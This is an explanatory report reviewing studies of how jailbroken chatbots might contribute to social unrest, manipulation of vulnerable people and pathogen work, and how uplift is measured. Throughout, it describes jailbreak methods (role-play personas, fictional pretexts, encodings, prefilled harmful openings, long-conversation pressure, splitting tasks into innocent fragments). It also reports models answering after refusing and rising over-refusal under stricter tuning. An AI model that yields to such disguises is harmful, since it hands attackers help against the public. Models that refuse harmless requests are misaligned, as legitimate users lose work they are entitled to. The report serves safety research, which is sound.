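# Jailbroken chatbots and large-scale harm: what the studies show about social unrest, manipulation of vulnerable people and pathogens

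## What a jailbreak is and what counts as uplift

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue a text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to help with a request it was trained to refuse.

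Jailbreaks are easy to document. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found one for every system whose safeguards they attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It is much harder to tell how much a jailbroken chatbot helps someone who wants to do large-scale harm, because there are several steps between getting an answer and causing a riot or an epidemic, and most studies look at only one or two of them.

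### From training text to safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a system in stages. First they gather text from across the internet and clean it, sometimes removing passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Pre-training follows, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model contains knowledge of chemistry and history, and also a good deal about propaganda and fraud.

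A second round of training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the others. Safety tuning, the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. This is clear from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove their refusals.

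Developers build further protection around the finished model. Separate models called classifiers screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and block whatever they flag as dangerous. Staff may also check accounts and ban people who misuse the service. The word "safeguards" covers all of these measures, as well as safety tuning. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth", because if one layer fails, another may still catch the request. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can switch off the outer layers, and so may not need a jailbreak.

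Strict safeguards block some legitimate requests because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, an engineer who designs hospital ventilation may ask how long a virus survives in the air. If a chatbot refuses to answer the engineer, that is called an over-refusal.

### Single and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks use a pretext, such as claiming to need the information for research. Others disguise the request so that it no longer resembles requests the model was trained to refuse. Developers and governments use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for both kinds before criminals do.

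Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that end in an answer scored as harmful. The grader may be a person or another model, and the rate depends heavily on how strict the grader is. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a set of jailbreak attempts against a chatbot with and without added classifiers. The chatbot refused 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. If every answer other than a refusal counts as a success, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%.

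A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across many harmful requests. It is more worrying than an attack that produces one offensive remark, which is of little use to someone planning serious harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Definitions vary in strictness. Sharma and colleagues require the technique to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and to produce detailed, specific answers, whereas the UK AI Security Institute applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. Two teams testing the same system can therefore both be right when one reports no universal jailbreak and the other reports several.

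Sharma and colleagues argue that universality matters so much because of what novices, people without training in the field, need from a chatbot. Novices cannot check a scientific answer, so they need answers that are reliably right. A long technical procedure also raises many separate questions, and the chatbot has to help with nearly all of them in detail. This argument is convincing for work with pathogens but weaker for the other harms discussed here, since a person who wants one inflammatory leaflet needs only one good answer and can judge its quality by reading it.

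### Three harms and their routes to a large scale

The scale of social unrest depends on how many people a message reaches. If, to invent a figure, a false rumour about a minority brings one reader in 10,000 onto the street, it needs ten million readers to bring out a thousand people. A chatbot makes the rumour cheaper to write and vary, but Bengio and colleagues point out that putting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. They also report that AI companies investigating influence operations run with their own products found little evidence that people shared the material widely.

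Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, though they concede that researchers disagree about where honest persuasion stops. People who are isolated or in a mental crisis are among the most exposed. Manipulation affects people one at a time, and the harm in each case may not spread beyond the two parties, but the total grows with the number of cases. By the time of the 2026 report, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If conversations went badly wrong for one user in a million, 700 people a week would be affected.

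A swindler may jailbreak a chatbot to get help manipulating someone else. A vulnerable user may also talk a chatbot out of its safeguards and be harmed by its answers. Even without a jailbreak, companion products that developers have tuned to keep users engaged can foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs.

A single release of a pathogen could cause large-scale harm, because a contagious agent spreads without further effort from whoever released it. This is the concern behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which refers to "pandemic-scale threats" and aims to keep such capabilities out of novices' hands. So the number of users matters less than whether any one of them succeeds, and nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as one can with fraud.

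### Five links from answer to harm

For a jailbreak to contribute to any of these harms, five things have to hold.

1. The chatbot answers.
2. The answer is correct.
3. The answer adds to what a search would give.
4. The person can act on it.
5. The act has its effect.

If the third link breaks, the harm may still happen, but the chatbot has made no difference to it. If any other link breaks, no harm comes through the chatbot. The chain starts with somebody who means to do harm or is at risk of being harmed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a volunteer trial, makes the related point that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through someone's intentions and actions.

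Safeguards mostly aim to stop a model from answering, but getting round them can also make its answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a standard set of hard science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one kind of jailbreak and to 49% under another. A novice relying on such answers would often go wrong without knowing where. But this loss of accuracy is not a dependable protection. The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found kept accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards, and Cunningham's team expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability less.

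For harms that work through words, "correct" has to mean fit for purpose, since an inflammatory rumour is false by design. The third link also needs a different comparison, with a human writer's propaganda instead of a search engine's results. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written political propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. The AI-written text was persuasive but provided no uplift on that measure, although it may well have been cheaper to produce.

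What someone needs to act on an answer depends on the harm. A would-be agitator needs an audience, and a swindler needs the victim's trust. Someone working with a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and can fail because of small problems. In the laboratory trial, for example, chatbots gave volunteers made-up details about the equipment in front of them, which confused them badly. Defences outside the chatbot also operate at this stage. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, can screen requests to keep the material from someone who already has the instructions. The fifth link is the least studied because no researcher may let the act go ahead.

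### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the chatbot than with the best other means. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with the other means and *p*₁ is the chance when the person also has the chatbot, uplift can be expressed as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. For example, if the chance of success rose from 5% to 10%, the difference would be 5 percentage points and the ratio would be 2.

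The ratio and the difference are both correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a factor of 5, yet only 0.4 percentage points. If 1,000 people try, that rise produces 4 extra successes, while the doubling from 5% produces 50. Estimating additional harm therefore requires the difference and the number of people who try. The starting success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. A person who already succeeds 40% of the time cannot show an uplift above 2.5, however good the chatbot is.

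Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks scored on different scales. They suggest making trials large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a factor of 5. A trial of that size could easily miss the doubling in the invented case, even though the doubling adds more successes than the other uplift.

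When *p*₀ is zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a separate warning sign, because the chatbot has made possible something the person could not do before. The idea is sound, but a small trial cannot establish that *p*₀ is zero. One of the studies they list put eight people in each group. Even with a true success rate of 31%, a group of eight would produce no successes about one time in twenty, so seeing none is weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

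Published uplift figures are also ratios of different things. Many are ratios of scores. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collect, these range from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack on paper, to 2.5, for plans to acquire a weapon, written with help from Claude Opus 4. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high is better by the grader's criteria, but nobody has measured how much more likely it is to succeed. Other figures are ratios of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a chatbot had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. An odds ratio of that size would raise someone's chance of success from 5% to about 20%, or from 40% to about 76%, which is less than double.

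Organisations also disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute means the use of AI by bad actors for harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the term mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and does not define a method. When OpenAI uses the term, it has compared one version of a model with another, which leaves out the person using it.

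Even with an agreed definition, "the best other means" changes over time. Trials usually give the comparison group the internet and no chatbot. But search engines now include AI in their results, which exposes the comparison group to AI as well, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. A trial with this problem will tend to understate what AI as a whole adds.

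### Which studies test which links

| Kind of study | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt experiments on models | 1, and 2 if a specialist checks the answers | Whether the answer beats a search, and all that follows |
| Expert red teams | 1 against the full safeguards, and often 2 | Links 3 to 5 |
| Tests of public chatbots by journalists and campaigners | 1, in the product that ordinary users get | Usually 2, and links 3 to 5 |
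| Experiments on persuasion and fraud | 3 if there is a human-written comparison, and part of 5 | Reach outside the experiment, and whether a changed opinion leads to an act |
| Trials with novices | 3 and 4 on harmless stand-in tasks, and 2 indirectly | Link 5, and the step from the stand-in to the real task |
| Records of real misuse | 1, 4 and 5 in single cases | Link 3, since nobody knows what the person would have done without the chatbot |

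Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. A long list of successful attacks is good evidence about the safeguards, but a reader cannot use it to estimate uplift.

Trials with novices come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, so a difference between the groups is likely due to the chatbot. For ethical and legal reasons, participants do a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium, and how close the resemblance is remains a matter of judgement. Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises readers to treat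 a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and participants, and to ask for more evidence before generalising to AI as a whole.

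## Why safety tuning stops plain requests and misses disguised ones

Safety tuning works well against openly harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to tuned and untuned versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. The untuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the tuned version gave none. For Gemma, tuning cut the rate from 85.4% to 2.1%. Commercial chatbots do about as well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of clearly forbidden requests in English-only tests of one message and one reply. Progress is not entirely steady, since Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 mishandled such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

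The same models often comply when a user disguises the request. The user may ask the chatbot to play a character not bound by its rules, or to make the harmful content part of a story. They may also start with innocent questions and move towards the harmful one over several messages, or write in a code, cipher or language that the model can read but that rarely appeared in its refusal training.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

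The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-team tests, first phrased plainly and then under more than two dozen disguises. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and Claude none, but each model answered 100% of the requests under at least one disguise. Reaching 100% required trying more than one disguise, as the best single disguise succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

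Wei and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. They call the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a disguise can make refusal conflict with the other two aims. For example, a user may add harmless-looking rules about wording that an ordinary refusal would break. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, so it begins to answer, and a refusal then becomes an unlikely continuation of the text. To check that the rules caused the harmful answers, Wei and colleagues reversed them so that they no longer ruled out a refusal. The share of harmful answers from GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

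The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this by putting requests into a standard text encoding. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to only 3%. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%.

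Training a model against a particular disguise helps, but the model may learn to recognise the disguise instead of the harm. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other disguises still worked. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it was reacting to the format.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals or training data, and they describe their confirmation of this account as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not sufficiently understood. The two causes are also hard to separate in practice, because the strongest attacks in the 2023 study exploited both at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement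 Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on that observation and hypothesizes that a model may resist several disguises one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is too unlike anything in its safety training.

Wei and colleagues predicted that bigger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and each new ability gives attackers another way to get around the safety training. Work aimed directly at jailbreaks has had more success. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI made the test, and the result doesn't show how Astra handles disguises outside the set. Even within the set, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried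 eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless another safeguard stopped them first.

### Tuning that reaches only the first words

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation based on how responses begin. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. Tuned models open their refusals in very similar ways. The tuned Llama-2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues wrote the opening of a refusal for the untuned Llama-2, which had never learned to refuse, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Training can therefore achieve a good safety score just by teaching the model how to begin its responses.

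Tuned models do seem to take this shortcut. When Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that tuned and untuned models give to each token of a harmful answer, the two differed mainly over the first few tokens. A line of probability shows why this is fragile. Let *x* be the request, *h*₁ the first token of a harmful answer and *h*₊ the rest of it. Then

P(*h*₁, *h*₊ | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₊ | *x*, *h*₁).

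If tuning pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero and the model looks safe, even though the second factor may still be close to one. In that case, an attacker who gets the first token in place by some other means faces almost no resistance. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the tuned Llama-2 went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57%.

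Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer directly, and Qi and colleagues note that Anthropic offered customers a similar function at the time. People using an ordinary chat window have to word their request so that the model produces that opening itself. The conditions on wording in Wei's experiment do roughly this, so shallow tuning helps explain why competing objectives are so easy to exploit. It may also explain why people can strip refusals from open-weight models so easily. After six rounds of further tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's behaviour changed most at the first few tokens.

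Safety tuning is shallow because people who write example answers for training do not start to help with a crime and then refuse in mid-sentence. Training by reward has the same gap, because it corrects only what the model writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and trained Llama-2 on them. Attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The training also helped against an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request, but that attack still worked in 18.4% of cases, down from 36.5%, so shallowness cannot be the only weakness.

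Later work supports the idea that refusals can extend further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method lowered the probability of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signals of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer continues, even though the text hardly reveals them. The model seems to have the information it would need to stop, but ordinary tuning does not get it to act on that information.

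### Reasoning models

Llama-2 and Gemma start answering at once, while reasoning models first write out long intermediate working, which should give them a chance to recognize a disguised request. Some developers train them to consult a written safety policy as they reason. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), evaluations have found that safety considerations appear in this working but frequently fail under attack.

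Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when refusal is determined in four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe correctly identified the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. The outcome also rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Most passages where the reasoning swung between helping and refusing had no measurable effect on the answer.

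Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision is not necessarily a bad one, because many requests are easy to judge. More damagingly, when they switched the reasoning off, the usual outcome stayed the same for at least 70% of prompts, and no model's reasoning reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals. Most of the published defences they tried also reduced one error while increasing the other. One cut harmful answers from the model Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% on a deliberately hard set of prompts, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 44.6%.

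*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at the end of a model's reasoning. In weakly tuned models, an internal signal associated with refusal stayed high while the model worked through a harmful request, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling 3% of them brought attack success below 10%. Better-tuned reasoning models showed little or no drop, so the problem seems to lie in particular models rather than in reasoning itself.

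Both teams needed access to the models' internals, so they used open-weight models, most of them fairly small. The largest commercial systems may behave differently. But the two studies agree that a model may discuss safety at length in its reasoning and still not refuse.

### Refusals over a long conversation

Developers mostly tune models on single requests, but real users can try again after a refusal. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had one copy of a model play a user who keeps pressing for harmful help and another copy play the assistant. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. The share of safe responses was 85% to 100% at the first reply, 38% to 61% at the sixth and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first.

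Salmani and Lewis found that a simulated user's messages tended to look safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. They suggest that earlier concessions make further ones more likely because they stay in the text that the model is continuing. This fits the idea that a model tends to continue the way it started. The evidence is thin, though, since a single automated grader judged all the messages, and a follow-up question can look innocent to a grader while still pursuing the original aim.

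Other tests suggest that this erosion is far from universal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), measures how often a model first refuses a request and later carries it out. The figure was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and no more than 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held 15 conversations with leading commercial models and succeeded in four. That is too few conversations to give a reliable success rate, but three of the four successes came in the first round, so long conversations cannot explain them.

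### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Attackers can also get round refusal training by splitting a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models with 100 harmful requests. In one condition the text contained the whole request. In the others it contained two to four incomplete fragments, which the model had to combine to work out what the user wanted. With no other text around the request, every model responded safely to every explicit request, but the average rate of safe responses fell to between 52% and 60% when the models had to infer it. In a text of 64,000 tokens, the average was 95% for explicit requests and between 40% and 45% for scattered fragments. These figures somewhat overstate how safe the models were, because "safe" included any answer that did not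 fully meet the harmful request.

Poor comprehension does not seem to be the reason. When Fu and colleagues gave one of the models, GPT-oss-20b, harmless requests split in the same way, it pieced them together correctly at least 95% of the time. Safety also varied widely between models. In the longest texts, GPT-5.2 was safe in 75% to 82% of cases, against 13% to 18% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and 2% to 14% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than its predecessor and was also the weakest on explicit requests in texts of that length, at 55%. General progress in AI therefore does not by itself make models safer on this test, although some developers have improved a good deal.

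More reasoning helped here. For the larger GPT-oss-120b, the share of safe responses in the longest texts rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. Ri and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning changes little. It may matter more when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. But Ri and colleagues also found that reasoning made a smaller model from the same family refuse more requests in general, including harmless ones, so part of the gain may be indiscriminate caution.

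In Fu's experiment, the model receives all the pieces of the request together. An attacker can instead send each piece in a separate conversation, so that the model receives only an innocent question each time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses this approach to test AI agents. A language model divided 253 harmful tasks into about six steps each, aiming to keep any single step from containing both the ability and the details that together make the task harmful. Three separate screening models then judged each step on its own. The dividing model was given only the task and a description of the setting, so an attacker may not need the expertise to break up a task. Someone still has to put the results together correctly, though, and a novice could easily make mistakes in doing so.

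Developers have to look at longer stretches of activity to catch this, because no single message contains the evidence of harm. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, and OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations. Neither measure works against someone who spreads the pieces of a request over several companies' chatbots or runs an open-weight model at home.

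### When the text does not show the intent

Even a request that is not split into parts may give no sign of its purpose. This is a more serious problem for some harms than for others, but the evidence for comparing them is indirect because the experiments above mostly pool many kinds of harmful requests.

Incitement is hard to tell from ordinary political writing. A legitimate campaign speech and a leaflet meant to start a riot both name a grievance, say who is to blame and urge people to act. The difference may be whether the claims are true, or what happened in the town the night before, and the chatbot usually lacks both pieces of information. Safety tuning can teach a model to refuse requests for slurs and open calls for violence, but a user can ask for the text without them and add them by hand.

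Manipulation is hard to identify from text alone because it depends on the relationship between two people. The same warm message asking a lonely man to trust the sender could come from his daughter or a swindler. Advertisers, charities and worried relatives all have good reasons to ask for persuasive text. In both these areas a plain request will often succeed without a jailbreak, so a low rate of successful jailbreaks would be a poor measure of how much help people can get.

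Requests about pathogens tend to contain more clues, such as the name of a dangerous organism or a question about giving it a property that few researchers need. Developers can use these clues to restrict whole topics, though this makes some legitimate research harder. They could not restrict persuasion in the same way without making a chatbot useless for everyday writing. Much of the work with pathogens is still ordinary biology, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions about growing or storing a microbe as someone with bad intentions. Task splitting also matters more here than for a leaflet, because the work raises so many separate questions.

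Making models more suspicious in general can make them refuse many more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety tuning. The more cautious version still gave unsafe answers to 18% of the split requests, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2%.

A chatbot can also ask what the information is for. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations that opened with a flat refusal recovered the most helpfulness once the user had explained a harmless purpose. But refusing first brought no lasting gain in safety, because conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness whatever the first reply was. A model that accepts honest explanations has little basis for rejecting invented ones, because they look the same. To tell them apart, a developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof that an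 account belongs to a working laboratory.

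## Which harmful instructions chatbots have given in prompt experiments

In a prompt experiment, researchers write a fixed set of harmful requests, send them to one or more chatbots with and without a jailbreak, and count the harmful answers. The difference between the two counts shows how many harmful answers the jailbreak added. Most of these experiments pool many kinds of harm into one success rate, so finding the results on unrest and manipulation takes some sorting. There are very few results on pathogens.

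### An experiment with 43 kinds of harm

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, reported a separate result for each kind of harm, though the models they tested are long out of date. They drew up 43 categories of content that AI companies' usage policies forbid, from xenophobia to tax evasion. Their attack tells a model to play a character who would gladly help with the forbidden task. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, five suitable characters and three versions of the instructions for playing each character. The team collected three answers to each version, which made 45 answers per category and 1,935 from each model. This took less than $3 and ten minutes per category.

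The three models were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. Without the characters, GPT-4 and Vicuna each gave harmful answers 0.23% of the time, and Claude 2 did so 1.40% of the time. With them, the rates rose to 42.48% for GPT-4, 61.03% for Claude 2 and 35.92% for Vicuna. The paper's abstract and table both give these figures, but one sentence swaps those for Claude 2 and Vicuna. In 36 categories, the attack produced at least one harmful answer from every model. Cannibalism was the only category in which it produced none from any model.

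Shah and colleagues point out that GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose by a factor of 185, but the starting rate was based on only two harmful answers. Each model gave 20 answers per category without a character, or 860 in all, and GPT-4's rate was 0.23%. With four harmful answers instead of two, the factor would have been about 91. The rise of 42 percentage points is much less sensitive to chance.

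The low starting rates, such as GPT-4's 0.23%, are also a poor guide to how well the models refused harmful requests, because many of the questions were bland. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and its safety tuning kept it from writing openly harmful ones. The question for advocating genocide, for example, asked for thoughts on methods of population control, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The experiment mainly measured how readily a model takes on an unpleasant character and how ugly its answers then become.

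Results varied enormously between categories. These are the ones closest to unrest and manipulation, with the number of harmful answers that each model gave in 45 attempts:

| Category | Average rate | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenophobia | 96.30% | 44 | 45 | 41 |
| Cult behaviour | 84.44% | 45 | 45 | 24 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 82.96% | 35 | 39 | 38 |
| Religious intolerance | 73.33% | 32 | 33 | 34 |
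| Violence | 45.19% | 14 | 31 | 16 |
| Terrorist activities | 30.37% | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Civil unrest | 22.22% | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Self-harm or suicide | 15.56% | 2 | 17 | 2 |

Each category's 45 answers all responded to a single question, so a different question could have moved a category well up or down the list. GPT-4, which also graded the answers, missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

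### Unrest

Fomenting civil unrest ranked near the bottom of the 43 categories, with 30 harmful answers out of 135. This low count doesn't show that the models had strong protection against it, because they were asked only for thoughts on the current state of society, and a character can complain about society at length without calling for unrest.

In the published example, Claude 2 called the system corrupt and the people oppressed, and demanded a revolution. The text gives no place, date or course of action, and names no opponent more specific than a greedy elite. Still, Claude 2 called for the overthrow of a political order when the question had not asked for it. Nobody tested whether the model would help to organise a riot or whether the text would influence readers. Shah and colleagues also picked their examples by hand, so the other harmful answers may well be milder.

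Some of the other categories are closer to how a riot might start. A false rumour about a minority would fall under xenophobia, religious intolerance or disinformation, and all three models failed often in those categories. GPT-4's published answer on disinformation is also more like a plan than its answer on unrest. It sets out four steps for spreading a message. The researchers blacked out parts of two steps, and the rest would be familiar to anyone who has worked on an election campaign.

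In July and August 2023, a team of terrorism researchers tested five chatbots with requests that an extremist might make. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, and two smaller products called Nova and Perplexity. The requests covered polarising text, disinformation, recruitment, tactical knowledge and attack planning. For each topic, the team wrote one direct request and one that put the same aim into a story or a hypothetical case. They sent each request to each chatbot five times without a jailbreak and five times with each of eight jailbreaks they had found online, which produced 2,250 answers.

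The team counted any relevant answer as a success, however vague. The chatbots gave relevant answers to 87% of the requests for polarising text, 61% of those for tactical knowledge, 52% for disinformation, 30% for attack planning and 21% for recruitment. This order fits the earlier point that incitement is hard to tell from ordinary political writing. Requests for emotive text rarely contain words that suggest terrorism, whereas the requests about recruitment and attacks used terms such as "Islamic State" and "suicide bomber". The tactical figure includes a question about treating a gunshot wound without medical help, which people with no connection to terrorism might also ask.

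Overall, requests succeeded 50% of the time with an added jailbreak and 49% without one. The test's design explains much of this similarity, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks are useless. Before the main test, the team discarded indirect requests that got no response, so half of the requests were already known to get through. The indirect requests also used a fictional or hypothetical pretext, which is itself a common kind of jailbreak. Over the whole test, they succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 35% for direct requests. The jailbreaks from the internet therefore added little to a pretext that often worked already. They did help with recruitment, disinformation and polarising text, but they made answers about tactics and attack planning less likely.

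The differences between products were larger. Nova, Perplexity and the newer version of ChatGPT all ran on GPT-4 at the time, yet their success rates were 54%, 75% and 38%. How a company sets up its product can evidently matter a good deal, and someone refused by one chatbot may get an answer from another that uses the same model.

### Manipulation of vulnerable people

In Shah's experiment, encouraging self-harm or suicide had one of the lower success rates, but the models differed widely. Claude 2 gave harmful answers in 17 of 45 attempts, compared with two each for GPT-4 and Vicuna. The question asked how people cope with intense despair. In the published answer, Claude 2 told the reader that things will never improve. The answer describes no method and contains no checkable facts, but reading it could be enough to hurt a person in crisis.

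A person in despair would be unlikely to get this answer by accident, because someone first had to tell the model which character to play. For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the researchers did this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes and a user usually does not see. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so they put the character in the user's message. The experiment therefore most closely resembles a case in which a careless or malicious developer builds a chatbot on one of these models and vulnerable people use it.

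The UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) used openly harmful requests instead. It covers five unnamed models already in public use and gives jailbreak results for four. Some requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the institute wrote others that it kept private. According to a report on the news site Nordot, one of the public requests was for text convincing someone to commit suicide.

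Most models refused most of the plain requests, although one complied with up to 28% of the private ones. The institute then devised a simple attack for each model, tuning it on a few requests and testing it on others. Every model complied with almost every request at least once in five tries. Counting any success in five tries suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it gives a higher rate than a single attempt would.

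The institute did not list the few requests that failed, so the models may not have written the text urging suicide, but with so few failures, most of them probably did. The institute graded these answers for compliance and did not measure how such a text would affect the person who received it. A swindler or an abuser would also have to choose the right moment and know what the victim was afraid of, and a single request to a chatbot does not test either.

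### Pathogens

None of Shah's 43 categories concerns pathogens. The closest results are instructions for making methamphetamine and a bomb, which the paper prints with key details removed. They came from a second version of the attack, in which a person adjusted the characters and continued the conversation. Each attack took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours entirely by hand. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their grading did not consider whether the information was hard to find with a search engine. The grading covered only whether the content was harmful, not whether the chemistry was correct.

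The UK institute's test came closer, because its private requests were for information about dangerous capabilities that few people would need for a legitimate purpose. The institute did not break down the results by subject, so the share of these answers that concerned biology is unknown. It also had no correct answers it could report for the harmful questions. Instead, it asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack, and found that the attack did not substantially reduce accuracy.

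In a separate test without jailbreaks, the institute gave the five models more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions written by experts. Most of the models did about as well as specialists with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. A novice using one of these models could therefore get, in seconds, the kind of answer that might take a specialist an hour.

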